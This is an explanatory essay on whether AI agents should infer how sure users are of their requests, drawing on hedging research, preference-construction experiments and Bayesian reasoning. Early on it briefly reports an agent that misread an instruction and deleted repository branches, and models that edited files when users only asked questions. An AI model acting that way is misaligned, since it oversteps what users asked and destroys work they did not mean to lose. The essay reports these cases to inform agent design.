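# Should AI agents model how confident people are in their own instructions?

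## What it means to be unsure of one's own request

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run commands and send messages. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that instructs it. Principals are sometimes unsure what they want when they make a request, and their wording may not show it. Designers therefore have to decide whether an agent should estimate how sure its principal is, and what it should do differently when the principal seems unsure.

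Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "Maybe we should drop the old payments table." Dropping a table deletes it and all its records from the database, and only a backup can restore them. The agent has the access it needs, so it could run the command immediately. It could ask whether the user wants the table deleted. It could rename the table, wait a couple of weeks to see whether any program fails without it, and then delete it. Or it could treat the remark as the start of a discussion, check what still reads from the table, and report back without changing anything. Each response would suit some users who might type that sentence, and would annoy or seriously harm others.

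Developers have given agents conflicting advice about such remarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) included a sample prompt telling the agent that if a user asks "should we do x?" and its answer is yes, it should go ahead and do x. An agent with that prompt might well delete the table if it agreed that the table was useless. The sample prompts in OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, still favour action, but they have the agent stop before irreversible or destructive steps. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists dropping database tables as an operation that warrants confirmation. In one case from an incident log at Anthropic, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. Lim and Neo's *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three recent models with a simulated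 user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. The models still changed files in 6 to 31 of 100 coding sessions, depending on the model.

### Five things "maybe" can mean

Aijmer (2025), in *Maybe or perhaps?*, studied the word in recorded British conversation. Its core meaning is that something is possible, without suggesting that it is likely or unlikely, and it implies that there are alternatives. Other uses have developed from this meaning, and at least five of them matter to an agent.

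The user may doubt the goal. Someone who says "Maybe we should drop it, I keep going back and forth on whether we want that history" has not decided. One of Aijmer's speakers, who reacts badly to squid, thinks aloud in the same way about a bag of frozen seafood. She says maybe she can desensitise herself, or maybe she could just eat it and hope for the best.

A user may also be sure of the goal but unsure of the means or the facts. For example, a user who wants a tidy database might say of a table, "Maybe we should drop it, if nothing has read from it since the migration." This user would decide as soon as they saw a list of the programs that use the table, and the agent can usually produce that list itself.

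A user who says "Maybe drop it, or archive it, I don't mind, so long as it stops turning up in reports" is being flexible. They would accept either outcome, so an agent that asked them to choose would only waste their time.

Sometimes the remark is a request for an opinion, as when a user says of a table, "Maybe we should drop it? You've just been through the whole database." Aijmer reads a speaker's "maybe I should get some lipstick" as a polite way of asking for advice. The user asking about the table wants an answer and would be shocked if the agent deleted it.

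Finally, "maybe" can be a way of being polite. A team lead who has already made the decision writes, "Maybe we should drop the old payments table before Friday's release," and means it as an instruction. In Aijmer's recordings, someone tells a companion with an injured leg that "you should maybe go in and get some ice on that", and shows no sign of really doubting the advice.

A single "maybe" can do two of these jobs at once, so hedges are harder to sort than the examples suggest. They still carry information. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) reviews experiments in which listeners accurately inferred from hedges what a speaker knew. In another experiment, strangers who had to agree on what happened in a film clip often hedged their contributions, presumably to show that they were open to correction. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that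 people also hedge to be polite, that they hedge more when the consequences are serious, and that hearers who ignore the speaker's perspective can misread the hedges. A "maybe" about deleting payment records could therefore reflect how serious the deletion is as much as how unsure the speaker is. Most of this evidence comes from people talking to other people, and they may hedge differently with a machine.

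### The agent's uncertainty and the principal's

An agent's uncertainty about what the user meant is easily confused with the user's own uncertainty about what they want. Either can occur without the other, as four versions of the payments request show.

| | The author is sure | The author is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wording | "Drop payments_2019. I checked and nothing uses it." | "Drop payments_2019." The user is still wondering whether the finance team will need the refund records. |
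| Ambiguous wording | "Drop the old payments table." The database holds two old ones, and the user means payments_2019. | "Clean up the old payments stuff." The user has not decided which tables count as old, or whether to delete or archive them. |

A clarifying question works well when the user knows what they want but has worded it ambiguously. If the agent asks "Do you mean payments_2019 or payments_legacy?", that user already has the answer and can give it in a few seconds. A user who wrote "clean up the old payments stuff" may not have an answer. They might say "not sure, what do you think?", which is at least informative. They might also pick one because they feel they are expected to, and the agent would then have what looks like a firm instruction. Psychologists who study preference construction have found that people often form a preference while stating it, so the question itself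 can shape the reply.

A user who is unsure of a request but words it clearly poses a different problem, because no ambiguity prompts the agent to ask. Such users may be common. One participant in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people delegate long tasks to AI and to other people, felt that a list of instructions to an AI had a certain "finality". She added checkpoints where the AI needed her approval to continue. An unsure user who doesn't think to do that will seem more certain than they are.

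Common design advice deals mainly with the agent's side. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for agent design, recommends that an agent clarify the user's goal "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". It traces ambiguity to users who do not realise that they need to be specific, users who do not know what the agent can do, and the looseness of ordinary language. It does not list users who have not made up their minds. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to covering them. It has the agent score its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or has a specific intent that they failed to communicate. This separates flexibility from underspecification, where an instruction leaves open something that matters to the outcome. An undecided user fits neither description,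 because they would not be happy with any valid option and have no specific intent to communicate.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) gives users who are unsure of their own request a separate category. It reviews 198 research systems for writing, coding, design and similar work, and examines what each system's design presupposes about a detail the user left out. The user may be content with any reasonable choice, may have decided without saying so, or may still be undecided but able to accept some options and reject others on seeing them. Questions appear as a remedy in the last two cases, but they serve different purposes. One system in the review detects ambiguity in an instruction and asks narrowing questions until none remains. Another holds an open-ended conversation that turns a vague worry about health into a structured self-experiment. Open-ended questions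 can help an undecided person, and so can a set of concrete options. Options also carry a risk, described in the paper as "A different candidate set would have produced a different intent," because what the system shows people partly shapes what they come to want.

Ram and colleagues also coded whether systems draw the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between a desire, which a person may still weigh against others, and an intention, which settles what the person will do and resists reconsideration. Almost none did; they acted on whatever the user communicated. The review covers published research prototypes and leaves out tools for operational control, so it is weak evidence about commercial agents with access to a live database. Still, it suggests that researchers have paid far more attention to what users mean than to how firmly they have decided.

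A request is firm if the person making it would not revise it on reflection or on learning something new, and tentative if they readily would. The courteous team lead's request is firm despite the "maybe". The user who is worrying about refund records is making a tentative request, although "Drop payments_2019" contains no hedge.

### Probability, evidence and expected value

Reasoning about a principal's confidence requires three ideas from probability and decision theory. The simplest is that a probability can express a degree of belief. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to a request being firm, that number is how strongly the agent believes the user would stand by the request, not a measure of randomness in the user's head. Such estimates are calibrated if about 80% of the requests the agent rates at 0.8 turn out to be firm.

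Bayes' rule says how to change a degree of belief when evidence arrives. Take 100 requests to delete a table, and suppose that 80 are firm and 20 tentative. Suppose also that users put a "maybe" in 20% of their firm requests, out of courtesy or habit, and in 70% of their tentative ones. That makes 16 firm requests with a "maybe" and 14 tentative ones. Of the 30 requests that contain the word, 16 are firm, so on reading "maybe" the agent should lower its estimate from 80% to about 53%. In symbols:

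P(firm | "maybe") = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.53

The size of the drop depends on how often this user says "maybe" when they are sure. If they say it in 60% of their firm requests, the same calculation gives 48 firm requests to 14 tentative ones, or a 77% chance that the request is firm, so the word barely changes the agent's estimate. If they say it in only 5% of their firm requests, the estimate falls to 22%. In the 2014 recordings that Aijmer used, speakers aged 25 to 34 said "maybe" about 1,180 times per million words, while those over 60 said it about 400 times. Women used it about a third more often than men. These counts do not separate doubt from courtesy, but they make it unlikely that one reading of the word will suit everyone.

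Some software already revises its guesses about users in a roughly similar way. GUM, a system that Ram and colleagues discuss, observes what a person does on their computer, assigns a confidence to each guess about what they want, and updates it as more evidence comes in. But that number measures only how likely the guess is to be right. GUM could assign high confidence to the guess that a user is thinking of deleting a table while the user is still undecided about deleting it.

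An agent can choose between actions by comparing their expected values. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Here, value is measured in minutes of the user's time, with zero for leaving the table alone. In this invented example, deleting the table at once saves 10 minutes if the request was firm and loses 600 if it was not, because someone has to restore the data. Renaming the table saves 8 minutes if the request was firm, since the table must still be deleted later, and loses 2 if it was not. With a 53% chance that the request was firm, immediate deletion has an expected value of about −277 minutes and renaming about +3. Deletion has the higher expected value only when the agent is more than 99.7% sure that the request is firm.

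### Whether to estimate, and what to do with the estimate

Whether an agent should estimate its principal's confidence is a separate question from how it should use that estimate. When a request seems tentative, the agent could act differently, or it could only mention the doubt and carry on. A person could support estimating confidence but think the estimate should change the agent's actions very little.

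The case for estimating confidence begins with the fact that an agent can't avoid assuming something about it. An agent that executes every remark treats all its principals as sure, while one that confirms every remark treats them all as doubtful. Anthropic's guide for developers includes a sample prompt for each policy. One has the model infer the most useful likely action and proceed when intent is unclear, and the other has it default to research and recommendations. Either prompt sets one default for every user, and mistakes occur in both directions. According to the guide, "can you suggest some changes" sometimes brings only suggestions when the user wanted edits, while the models that Lim and Neo tested made edits when the user wanted an explanation. Even a rough estimate would let the agent retire the table promptly for the team lead and start a discussion with the user who keeps going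 back and forth. Ram and colleagues propose something similar, with a preview or suggestion when the user seems weakly committed and execution when the commitment is strong. Assistance games, which model a machine that shares a person's goal but has to infer it from what the person does, provide a theoretical argument too. In these models, how far the machine should defer to a person's choice depends partly on how reliably that choice reflects what the person wants.

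The case against modeling confidence is that the estimate would rest on thin evidence, and its errors would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. An agent that mistakes courtesy for doubt gives less weight to instructions from anyone who speaks gently. Treating people as less sure than they are also edges towards paternalism, which means interfering with a choice for the chooser's own good. Users who are unsure can always say so, and there may be a simpler rule that needs no theory of the user's mind. In the payments example, renaming was better than deletion at almost any level of confidence, so an agent that only checked whether it could undo the action would have chosen just as well. OpenAI's sample prompts take much the same approach, instructing the agent to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them, and stop before anything destructive.

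How useful it is to estimate a user's confidence then depends on how many requests a rule based on reversibility doesn't cover. "Maybe rewrite the report in a more formal tone" is trivial to undo, yet the user could spend an hour reading a draft they never really wanted. Knowing that the change is reversible is therefore not enough to decide whether to start, but an estimate of the user's confidence might be, if the agent can make one that is accurate enough.

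## How people form preferences and how well they know their own minds

An agent can only estimate how sure its user is of a preference if the user has one. Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people do, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and snacks. Their experiments support the idea of preference construction, which is that people often form preferences when asked about them, and show how much the form of a question can change the answer. Researchers have also found that the choices people say they feel sure of are only somewhat more stable than their other choices.

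### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic once ran an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), describes a typical pair of the bets they offered, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
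- The long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The safer bet gave players an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave them a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. Each player chose which bet they would rather play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

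Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It violates procedure invariance, the principle that the order of someone's preferences should not depend on the method used to elicit them. Weight obeys the equivalent principle: if one stone is heavier than another on a pan balance, it will also be heavier when each is weighed separately on a scale. Write S for the safer bet, L for the long shot, and C(S) and C(L) for the prices. If each price is worth exactly as much to the player as the bet itself, a reversal leads in a circle:

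S is better than L, which equals C(L), which is more than C(S), which equals S.

Such a player can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose the player prices the long shot at 15 chips and the safer bet at 10, and will buy or sell at those prices. A trader sells the player the long shot for 15 chips, lets the player swap it for the safer bet, which the player prefers, and then buys the safer bet back for 10. The player has lost 5 chips and holds no bet, and the trader can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic did something like this to participants who persisted in the pattern.

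Many economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible explanations that would make the result irrelevant to economics, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They controlled for these and, to their surprise, still found reversals. Other economists raised the stakes or put the money on the desk in front of the participant, and the reversals persisted.

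In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out what causes the inconsistency. They had participants choose between each bet and a sum of cash that lay between their prices for the two bets. Someone who prices the long shot at 15 chips but would rather have 12 chips than play it has overpriced it. Only 10% of the reversals were truly circular preferences. The other 90% arose because people priced bets differently from how they chose between them, and by far the most common error was overpricing the long shot. Because a price is an amount of money, people setting one seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little. When the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

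When people choose between options, they give extra weight to whatever they consider most important. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

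An agent could run into the same problem and get two sincere answers that support opposite actions. If it asked a user whether they would rather keep the refund history or have a tidier database, the user might choose the history, because losing records sounds worse than clutter. But if it asked what the history is worth per month, the same user might name a sum below the cost of storing it.

### Three umpires

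Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compared three views of preference to three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls balls and strikes as he sees them. On this view, a preference exists in the way body temperature does, and people report it as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second calls them as they are. On this view, people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says that they "ain't nothing till I call them". On this view, people construct a preference when someone asks for it.

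Slovic argued that the evidence fits the last view best. The multiplication-table view can't easily explain why most people who choose one bet put a higher price on the other. The body-temperature view is harder to dismiss, since its defenders can say that people have a real preference, which either pricing or choosing distorts. But they would need a way to tell which answer is distorted. Tversky and his colleagues called the long shot "overpriced" only relative to people's choices, which they did not assume were the true preferences.

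Slovic limited his claim that people construct their preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. People choose among these using whatever shortcuts get them to a decision. They start from a number and adjust it, rely on the most prominent feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think of further advantages of one option until the conflict goes away. Some requests to an agent reflect settled preferences, and others don't. A database administrator who has retired dozens of tables probably has a settled view about the next one, while someone commissioning their first website may have no view about its layout until they see one.

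If people construct preferences in response to questions, whoever asks the questions has some responsibility for the result. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent in medicine. Under the usual model of shared decisions, the doctor supplies information and the patient supplies preferences. MacLean objected that a doctor who explains and frames the options is helping to construct those preferences. He thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, which takes more conversation than the usual procedure. An agent that gives a user three options to choose from is in much the same position as the doctor.

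### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

People's answers to related questions can fit together even when they don't reflect a real preference, as Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 MBA students six products that cost about $70 on average. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device could hold them to either answer, so the purchases were real.

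Those two digits are unrelated to a keyboard's worth, but the students' valuations rose with them. The table compares the average prices offered by the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
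| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The order of the valuations was much more stable. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one, though they had little idea how much any of these items was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues propose that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine. If the digits produce a price of $25, which is within that range, the student says yes or no for whatever reason comes to mind. That answer then becomes a precedent for later ones. A student who agreed to $25 for the average bottle has to value the rare one at more than $25 to be consistent. Someone who saw only the later answers would find sensible, orderly preferences and would not know that they rested on an arbitrary number.

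Unfamiliarity with the goods does not fully explain the effect. In a further experiment, 132 people, mostly MIT students, listened to a 30-second high-pitched scream through headphones before putting a price on hearing it again. After listening, some considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then stated the payment they would need to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three more studies, in which some people who had sampled an experience still had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

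### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

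Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face they had been handed, and sometimes cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Independent raters judged these explanations to be as certain, detailed and emotionally engaged as explanations of real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. In a later study, they found that people who had accepted a swap tended to choose the substituted face when they saw the same pair again, so the swap could change their later preferences.

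Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking. A user would presumably notice if an agent deleted a table they had asked it to keep, but would be more likely to miss a smaller substitution. A user who asked for a concise report and received a formal one instead might well accept it, and might sincerely explain why they had wanted a formal report. Asking users to justify a request is therefore a poor test of whether they wanted it beforehand.

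### The case for stable preferences

Many preferences are nonetheless stable, and some of the evidence comes from the same line of research. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, had people rate how much they liked 108 sweet snacks, then rate them all again later. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.86, so people know roughly how much they like familiar snacks and do not form a new preference each time they are asked.

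Experience can also remove preference reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated them in experimental markets where participants made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and faced heavy penalties for inconsistency. This matters for agents because some users get similar feedback and penalties in their work, such as an engineer who has deleted the wrong table and spent a night restoring it.

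But people can learn to be consistent without discovering a preference they had all along. A trader who loses money on reversals might settle on any coherent set of prices, just as the MBA students did. Mere exposure also seems to do little. Participants in the noise experiments heard the sound repeatedly, and according to Ariely and colleagues the influence of the starting price did not fade. The players at the Four Queens presumably had some betting experience, too.

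Other researchers have questioned how strong the effect of arbitrary numbers is. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. They suggest that valuations of lotteries might be relatively stable because people are fairly used to risky choices about money. Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, defended the original result. In a replication of the noise experiment, the effect was smaller in cents but similar in relative terms. The blog's statistical test also ruled out selective reporting as a likely explanation for the original findings, and one of its writers reproduces the social security study with his students every year.

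The effect is probably real, but its size varies a good deal with the goods and the setting. None of these experiments tested professionals on decisions in their own line of work, where evidence would be most useful to an agent. The safest generalisation is that people tend to know which of two familiar things they prefer, but are much less reliable about amounts and about things they have never had to choose before.

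### Measuring doubt about one's own decision

If some preferences are solid and others improvised, it would help if people could tell which are which. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, devised a simple way to ask. Suppose a participant says that a lottery with a 35% chance of paying $20 is worth $6 to them. On the next screen, the participant states how certain they are that they really value it at between $5.50 and $6.50. An answer of 70% means a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. More generally, cognitive uncertainty is the probability a person assigns to their best decision lying outside a narrow band around the decision they made:

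cognitive uncertainty = P(|best decision − actual decision| > κ)

Here κ is half the width of the band, or 50 cents in the example. The question is about the person's own preferences and reasoning. Nobody can know whether the lottery will pay out, but people can still be sure or unsure of what it is worth to them.

Participants reported at least some doubt about 83% of their lottery valuations, 93% of their answers to probability puzzles and 97% of their forecasts about the stock market. People who saw the same problem twice reported similar levels of doubt both times, with a correlation of about 0.7, so the reports weren't random.

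People who reported more doubt about their valuation of a lottery also tended to change it more when the lottery came up again. The correlation was modest, at 0.27 for the lotteries and 0.30 for the probability puzzles. With a correlation of 0.27, the more doubtful of two randomly chosen valuations would be the less stable one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, because two answers give only a rough measure of how much a person's valuations vary.

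A larger effect concerned how people responded to the facts. Enke and Graeber model a decision as a compromise between what a person works out and a default they would fall back on without thinking:

decision = λ × (result of thinking) + (1 − λ) × (default)

The weight λ is smaller when a person's thinking is less precise. Suppose that on full reflection someone would value one lottery at 10% of its prize and another at 90%, and that their default is 50%. If λ is 0.6, they will value the lotteries at 26% and 74% on average. The chance of winning still affects their answer, but much less than it should. In the data, too, each extra percentage point in the chance of winning raised the valuation by about 0.73 points for participants who reported no doubt, but by only about 0.40 points at a cognitive uncertainty of 50%.

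Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. When the experimenters wrote the probabilities as arithmetic problems to solve, participants reported more doubt and their answers became less sensitive to the probabilities. The doubt may only be a sign of imprecise thinking, and Enke and Graeber do not claim that it causes the insensitivity.

In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern beyond lotteries, which are an unusual kind of decision. They ran 31 experiments in which 8,200 participants made 89,000 decisions about saving, working, giving to others, voting, energy efficiency and many other topics. Each experiment varied one relevant fact, such as the wage for a task, and measured how strongly decisions responded to it. In 93% of the experiments, people who reported more cognitive uncertainty responded less. On average, responsiveness was one-third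 lower at 50% uncertainty than at 0%.

To avoid picking only favourable cases, Enke, Graeber and colleagues wrote to 29 prominent behavioural economists, described the hypothesis and offered to run an experiment on any suitable decision, according to an earlier version of the paper (2024). Twenty-four replied with a proposal. The results also held when the researchers multiplied the payments by ten, so lack of effort alone did not explain the uncertainty.

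Doubt depended heavily on the particular decision. Most participants had no doubt about how much to work for a wage of zero, and became less sure as the wage moved away from zero. When Enke and colleagues looked only at stable differences between people, the link between doubt and responsiveness shrank by three quarters. An agent therefore shouldn't rely only on sorting its users into decisive and indecisive ones, because the same person can be certain about deleting a log file and very unsure how long to keep customer records.

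These experiments also complicate the idea that people readily revise a tentative request when they learn something new. People who are unsure give more variable answers when asked the same question twice, yet they respond less to changes in the relevant facts. If an agent tells a user that archiving a table will cost ten times what they had assumed, and the user still says "archive it", the request may be firm, or the user may not know how a tenfold cost should affect the decision and have fallen back on a default.

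### Certainty about snacks

Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about a decision already made. Psychologists have also studied value certainty, which is how sure people are about how much they like each option before choosing between them. In *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, Lee and Coricelli (2020) had students rate 200 snacks three times each, in random order and without warning that items would repeat. The students also said how sure they were after each rating. Their ratings varied less for the snacks they were surer about, though the typical correlation was again modest (about −0.25).

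In a second study, people rated snacks, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again. The paper reports that greater certainty makes choices more consistent, more confident and quicker, and that it reduces the tendency to change one's ratings after choosing. The detailed results are weaker than that:

| What the researchers measured | Effect of greater value certainty | p-value |
|---|---|---|
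| Choices that agree with the ratings | More agreement | 0.108 |
| Confidence in the choice | Higher | 0.016 |
| Time taken to choose | Slightly shorter | 0.586 |
| Change in ratings after choosing | Smaller | 0.048 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The study's links to confidence and to preference change meet that standard, though the second only barely does. The link to consistency is suggestive, and the link to response time could easily be chance. The response-time result matters for designers who hope a machine could infer certainty from how quickly people respond. Even when students were only rating snacks, the correlation between certainty and speed was weak and changed sign by the third round. Lee and Coricelli did find that people tended to pick the option whose value they were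 surer of, even after accounting for how much they liked each one.

People commonly rate an item higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. The traditional explanation is that they feel uneasy about a difficult choice and talk themselves into it afterwards. Lee and Daunizeau proposed that much of the change happens before the choice, as people compare the options, notice things they had overlooked and revise their opinions until they feel confident enough to choose.

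They tested this on 123 people. One group rated the snacks, chose between pairs of them and rated them again. The other group rated the snacks twice before choosing, which shows how much ratings appear to shift from noise alone. The gap in ratings between chosen and rejected snacks widened by 5.0 points in the first group and 2.6 in the second, so choosing did change preferences, but about half of the apparent change was noise.

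Within the first group, preferences changed less when people had been sure of their ratings beforehand, and more when they were confident in the choice itself. The second finding fits poorly with the traditional explanation, since confident people have little unease to resolve. It also makes confidence a doubtful sign that a preference was there from the start. A user who says "definitely the second one" after comparing two drafts may have formed that preference only while comparing them.

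A person's overall confidence in an option also hides differences in how sure they are about its parts. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, asked people how sure they were of a snack's overall value, and of the pleasure and nutrition it offered. Certainty about pleasure contributed more to overall certainty than certainty about nutrition did, just as pleasure contributed more to overall value. Someone can therefore feel sure of a request because they are sure of the part they care about most. A user who badly wants a faster database might confidently approve a change without considering how it affects the backups.

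### Some people judge their own reliability better than others

People differ in how much confidence they express and in how well their confidence tracks the reliability of their choices. Psychologists call the latter metacognitive ability. They usually measure it by checking whether people are more confident when they are right. This doesn't work for preferences, because there is no correct answer.

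Plate, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, avoided the problem by treating confidence as a prediction of self-consistency, or how likely a person is to make the same choice again. They recruited 128 people online for two tasks. In one, participants chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. In the other, they chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery whose odds were sometimes partly hidden. After each choice, participants rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that it reflected their true preference.

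The researchers' model has two stages. It first estimates from a person's choices how much more they value one option than the other. It then divides that difference by the person's own estimate of how noisy their judgement is:

confidence = (difference in value) / (estimated noise)

People should be more confident in a choice when the options differ greatly in value, and when their judgement is steady. But they may misjudge how noisy their judgement is, and their estimate of that noise may vary from one decision to the next. In the model, this variation is called meta-uncertainty. The more of it a person has, the less well their confidence predicts whether they would make the same choice again.

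People whose confidence was informative in one preference task tended to have informative confidence in the other. The correlation was 0.58 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80), so about a third of the variation between people was common to both tasks, even though willingness to wait and willingness to gamble were barely related. The link was less clear with a visual task in which participants judged the tilt of a pattern. Only one of four comparisons between the preference tasks and versions of the visual task gave substantial evidence of a link.

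People also differ in how confident they generally are. Plate and colleagues describe two participants who were about equally good at the visual task but reported very different levels of confidence. In Enke and Graeber's data, differences between people accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in cognitive uncertainty within each kind of task. Women reported 5 to 11 percentage points more cognitive uncertainty than men, depending on the task. An agent that applied the same confidence threshold to everyone would therefore treat women's requests as tentative more often than men's, even if the requests were equally stable.

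These differences limit what an agent can infer from a stranger who says they are "80% sure", just as differences in how often people say "maybe" limit what it can infer from that word. An agent that has worked with someone for months could compare how confident they said they were with what they later changed. It should expect what it learns about one kind of decision to apply only partly to another.

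### What a confident answer leaves open

People's stated confidence in a choice weakly predicts whether they will stick with it. In both the lottery and the snack experiments, confidence correlated with stability at around 0.25 to 0.3. An agent can therefore treat a user's "I'm not really sure about this" as evidence that the choice may change, though the evidence is far from conclusive.

Confidence is much weaker evidence about where a preference came from. Someone can be right that they would make the same choice again, even if they would have chosen differently had the question been asked another way. Enke and colleagues say their findings on cognitive uncertainty do not address cases where people respond too strongly to something irrelevant, such as the framing of a question. None of the studies described here shows that people feel less sure of a price when an arbitrary number has influenced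 it.

Suppose an agent asks, "Shall I keep backups for 30 days?" The user, who has never thought about it, says yes and then plans around 30 days. The user might have accepted 180 days just as comfortably if the agent had suggested it. The request for 30 days is now firm, and the agent may have good reason to act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether the user has some truer preference underneath. Either way, the agent should not treat the user's confidence as independent support for 30 days, because the agent suggested that number.

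An agent has reason to track which preferences the user volunteered and which they adopted after it proposed a figure or a list of options. It could also ask about an important decision in two ways, such as by having the user choose between two retention periods and later asking what losing a month of records would cost them. If the answers conflict, the user probably has no settled preference yet. The agent learns less if the answers agree, because people tend to make later answers fit their first.

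## Estimating confidence from words, timing and behaviour

An agent can rarely ask a user the same question twice, as a psychologist can. It has the user's wording, what they do before and after, and perhaps how long they took to reply. Each gives some information about how sure the user is, but each also varies for reasons unrelated to doubt.

### Inferring the goal and the confidence together

From a single utterance u, the agent has to estimate both the user's goal, g, and their confidence in it, c. Bayes' rule covers the two together:

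P(g, c | u) ∝ P(u | g, c) × P(g, c)

Here P(g, c) is the prior, the probability the agent assigned to each combination of goal and confidence before reading the message. P(u | g, c) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal and confidence would word the request this way. The agent multiplies the two for each combination, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a user writes, "Maybe get rid of the old payments table," which could mean deleting it or archiving it. Before accounting for the "maybe", the agent considers the two goals equally likely and expects 80% of users with either goal to be sure of it. People hedge more when the consequences are serious, so suppose 40% of users who are sure they want a deletion would write "maybe", but only 10% of those who are sure they want an archive. Unsure users would write it 70% of the time in either case.

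| Goal and confidence | Prior | Chance of a "maybe" | Estimate after reading it (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, firm | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Delete, tentative | 10% | 70% | 21% |
| Archive, firm | 40% | 10% | 12% |
| Archive, tentative | 10% | 70% | 21% |

With these invented numbers, the "maybe" lowers the chance that the user is sure from 80% to 59% and raises the chance that they want a deletion from 50% to 68%. If the user then says they meant deletion, the chance that they are sure rises to 70%, and if they say they meant archiving, it falls to 36%. An agent that worked out the goal first and then applied one rule about hedges to every goal would miss this difference between the goals.

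The likelihood is the hard part, because people can word a request in endless ways. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, obtained it from a language model. They tested their system, CLIPS, partly on puzzles in which a person heads for one of four gems behind locked doors and asks a robot for help. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS works as follows:

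1. It lists the possible goals and gives them equal probability.
2. For each goal, it plans what a roughly sensible person would do and what they would want the robot to do.
3. It picks out notable actions from each plan and writes them as formal commands, such as handing over a particular key.
4. A language model, prompted with a few commands and matching everyday sentences, supplies the probability of the person's actual sentence given each command.
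5. CLIPS combines these probabilities with how well each plan fits the person's movements, and the robot takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals.

The language model therefore only rates how well a sentence fits each candidate, and doesn't have to infer what the person wants. On 30 puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human participants. It averaged 0.55 from the words alone and 0.31 from the movements alone.

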